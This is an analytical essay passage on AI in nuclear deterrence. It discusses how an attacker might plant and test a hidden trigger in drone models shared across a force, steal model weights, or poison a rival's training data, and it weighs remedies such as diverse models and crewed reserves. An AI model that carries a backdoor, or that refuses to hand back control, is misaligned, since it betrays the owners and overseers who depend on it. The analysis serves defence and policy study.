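An attacker has reason to doubt that a hack on a nuclear command system would work, because it cannot test the hack on the real target. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a test on the actual network might look like the start of a first strike. The attacker would have to rehearse on a model of the system, which could only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly classified network. Maintaining continuous access to the network also increases the risk of discovery.

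AI makes rehearsal easier in one respect, because an attacker who steals a copy of the model can run the trigger through it thousands of times in private. Two philosophers, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), write in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies' current cybersecurity cannot prevent theft by state actors. They put the companies at level two or three of a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to resist the most determined operations by well-resourced states.

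Stealing a model does not give an attacker a copy of the whole force. The owner may have trained its own version further on classified data or added software that filters the model's inputs. A painted marker that fools the model in the attacker's test images may fail in fog or when the drone approaches from another angle.

Sharing a model also helps the attacker test its work. With twelve independent units, making one fail reveals little about the other eleven. If all twelve run the same model, the attacker could trigger a single drone during an exercise, let its owner blame bad luck, and learn something about the whole force. The attacker would risk exposing the trigger, but it would need only one test. This point comes from the twelve-unit example, not from the nuclear literature.

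The owner can restore some of the attacker's doubt by replacing the force's models. Suppose the attacker is certain that its backdoor worked when planted, but thinks each update has a 10% chance of removing it. In the earlier worked example, a compromised force retaliates with probability 0.05 and a sound one with probability 0.9. One update therefore raises the attacker's estimate of the chance of retaliation from 5% to 13.5% (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9), which is enough to deter it. This works even if the backdoor survives the update, as long as the attacker thinks it might have been removed.

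Frequent updates also give an adversary more opportunities to plant a backdoor. In laboratory tests, backdoors have survived further training, so an attacker who had read that research might put the chance of removal much lower than 10%. If it thought the chance was 5%, its estimate of retaliation would be 9.25%, just under the threshold. Replacing the model with one of separate origin would give the attacker much more reason for doubt than training the old one further.

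Lindsay describes a related pressure, which he calls the cyber effectiveness window. The enemy's systems change once a war begins, so the attacker has a reason to act before it loses access, and doubt about how long a backdoor will last could make it hurry. Lindsay also expects any state that breaks into nuclear command to want an "insurance policy" against failure, such as other weapons that can destroy the enemy's forces or a strong deterrent of its own. This is one reason he thinks nuclear powers are the most likely to try. An attacker needs less insurance against an AI-operated conventional force, since failure would be less dangerous.

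All this restrains only an attacker that takes its own doubts seriously. In the wargame by Schneider and colleagues, some teams planned to hack the enemy's nuclear command without having any means of doing so. Horowitz expects similar overconfidence when an army has just adopted a technology. He thinks too little trust often follows, and that experience eventually brings expectations into line with what the technology can do. He is writing mainly about armies that trust their own AI too much, and says such an army might take more risks in a crisis. By the same logic, the danger from a planted backdoor may be greatest when backdoors are new and few officers have seen one fail.

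### Does AI erode secure retaliation?

So far the AI has been part of the force under attack, but most of the recent argument about AI and deterrence concerns how an attacker might use AI to find and destroy nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether this would end mutual assured destruction, and concluded that retaliation would probably remain possible. They see three ways a state might lose the ability to retaliate: an enemy could destroy all its weapons in one strike, cut off its command system, or intercept the missiles it fired back.

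Submarines are the hardest target. AI might combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the ocean is enormous and noisy, and seawater blocks radar. A defender can also jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Missiles on trucks are more exposed, because AI is good at searching images and American satellites already collect more of them than analysts can examine. The missiles' owners could still hang nets over roads and build decoys. By a figure Winter-Levy gave, the United States might spend $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a missile defence system that could stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

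Pimpale (2026) takes the opposing view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that secure retaliation has lasted because disarming a nuclear power costs too much, and that a large lead in AI could change this by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses the spending race. If AI did most of the design work and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, it would make sense to keep building interceptors. The leading country could then also afford radar satellites that detect the wakes of submarines, and underwater drones to follow them.

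The evidence for such large savings is incomplete. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. Even if AI eliminated both, 31% to 51% of the cost would remain, a two- to threefold saving. He thinks a tenfold saving is possible, but it would require AI to cut the price of manufacturing and parts as well. He gives reasons to expect this, such as the high cost of testing included in the price of satellite components, but nobody has yet built cheap interceptors this way.

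The disagreement also depends on how cheaply a country without advanced AI can respond. In Pimpale's account, the defender builds more silos, submarines and launchers, each of which costs more than the attacker spends to defeat it. In Winter-Levy and Lalwani's account, the defender hangs nets and builds decoys, which need little technology. Rivals would also see thousands of new satellites and have time to prepare. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's calmer view looks stronger for the next few years, because an attacker who has never rehearsed the operation must succeed against every kind of weapon at once.

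Rivals may not respond in time if an advance comes quickly and out of sight. Winter-Levy pointed out that they might not notice when a state gets better at analyzing data it already collects. He called the periods when one side's capabilities outrun the other's response windows of vulnerability. How dangerous these periods are depends partly on how much retaliation an attacker would accept. Many scholars think that destroying 90% of an enemy's arsenal is pointless because the rest would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long distinguished between losing two cities and losing twenty, and a leader who thinks this way might act on an AI system that was only nearly reliable.

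Others expect AI to help the defender more. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's argument that AI may make military deception more effective and work as a "fog of war machine", which would allow deterrence to hold. In Winter-Levy's example from missile defence, a country that knows others are watching its missile tests could distort them to poison the data an enemy's AI learns from.

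Geist and Lohn warned that fear of a disarming strike can do harm even if no state can carry one out. Pimpale expects worried governments to expand their arsenals, shorten decision times and rely more on launching as soon as they see a warning. Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that AI will end secure retaliation, but they still worry that a threatened country would turn to predelegation.

A country that fears for its nuclear deterrent may also try to sabotage its rival's AI. Pimpale lists poisoning training data and sabotaging training runs among the options open to a country that is falling behind. The same Perry World House piece describes "mutually-assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which, roughly, great powers restrain each other by being able to disable each other's most advanced AI projects. The proposal concerns AI development, but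 an operation against a company's training data could also affect military models built on the same data. A state trying to protect its nuclear deterrent could therefore compromise its rival's drones. None of these authors makes that argument, and the risk depends on how much the military and commercial models share.

### Diverse models, crewed reserves and simpler machines

Nuclear practice suggests three remedies, each with drawbacks, for a force that might fail all at once: different models, weapons with human crews, and equipment simple enough to check.

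Lindsay, like the NTI study group, recommends varied equipment, though he warns that making different systems work together becomes much harder as their number grows. For AI-operated forces, using several models also makes the "never" half of the always/never requirement harder to meet. Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance of being subverted so that its drones would attack the wrong side. A force with one model runs a 10% risk that some of its drones will do so, and a force with three runs a 27% risk. Requiring two of the three models to agree before any drone fires would cut the risk to about 3%. But an adversary could then stop the whole force by disabling two models instead of three, and models that make the same mistakes would often agree when they were wrong.

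A reserve with human crews avoids much of this problem. If twelve drones share one model and a separate crewed force has a one-in-five chance of surviving the attack, the chance that something survives rises from 5% to 24%. Dividing the drones among three models would raise it only to 14%. This comparison assumes the crewed force could do as much damage as the drones. The reserve also has to be separate from the model. Bombers whose targets and maintenance schedules come from the same model as the drones' orders would share some of its failures, and crews who rarely fly without the model's help may be slow to adapt if they lose it.

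In 2016 Robin Rand, the general in charge of American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said that his service planned to put crews in the new B-21 because he liked "the man in the loop". Horowitz suggests that some countries might choose otherwise, because a bomber or submarine without people aboard could stay out for months, and a country with few nuclear weapons might think this made its retaliation more secure. He expects most governments to hold back for fear of losing control, with Russia as a large exception. Removing the crew looks like a bad trade if the threat is a compromised model, because the country gains endurance but loses the people who might notice a problem.

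The nuclear study groups also recommended keeping some analogue equipment. The nearest equivalent for a drone would be a short conventional program that engineers can read line by line and that can bring the aircraft home or complete a fixed mission without the model. It would fight much worse than the model, and simple software can fail too. War on the Rocks cites the automated flight controls blamed for fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. The owner must also decide what switches control from the model to the program, because a compromised model may never hand over control and an enemy can jam a radio signal.

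These remedies will be easiest for countries that already have large and varied armed forces. Horowitz expects governments that trust their second strike to be less willing to take risks with AI, and says North Korea and Pakistan might find automation more tempting because they feel vulnerable. Such countries are also likely to have fewer crewed submarines and aircraft to hold in reserve, and fewer models to choose from.
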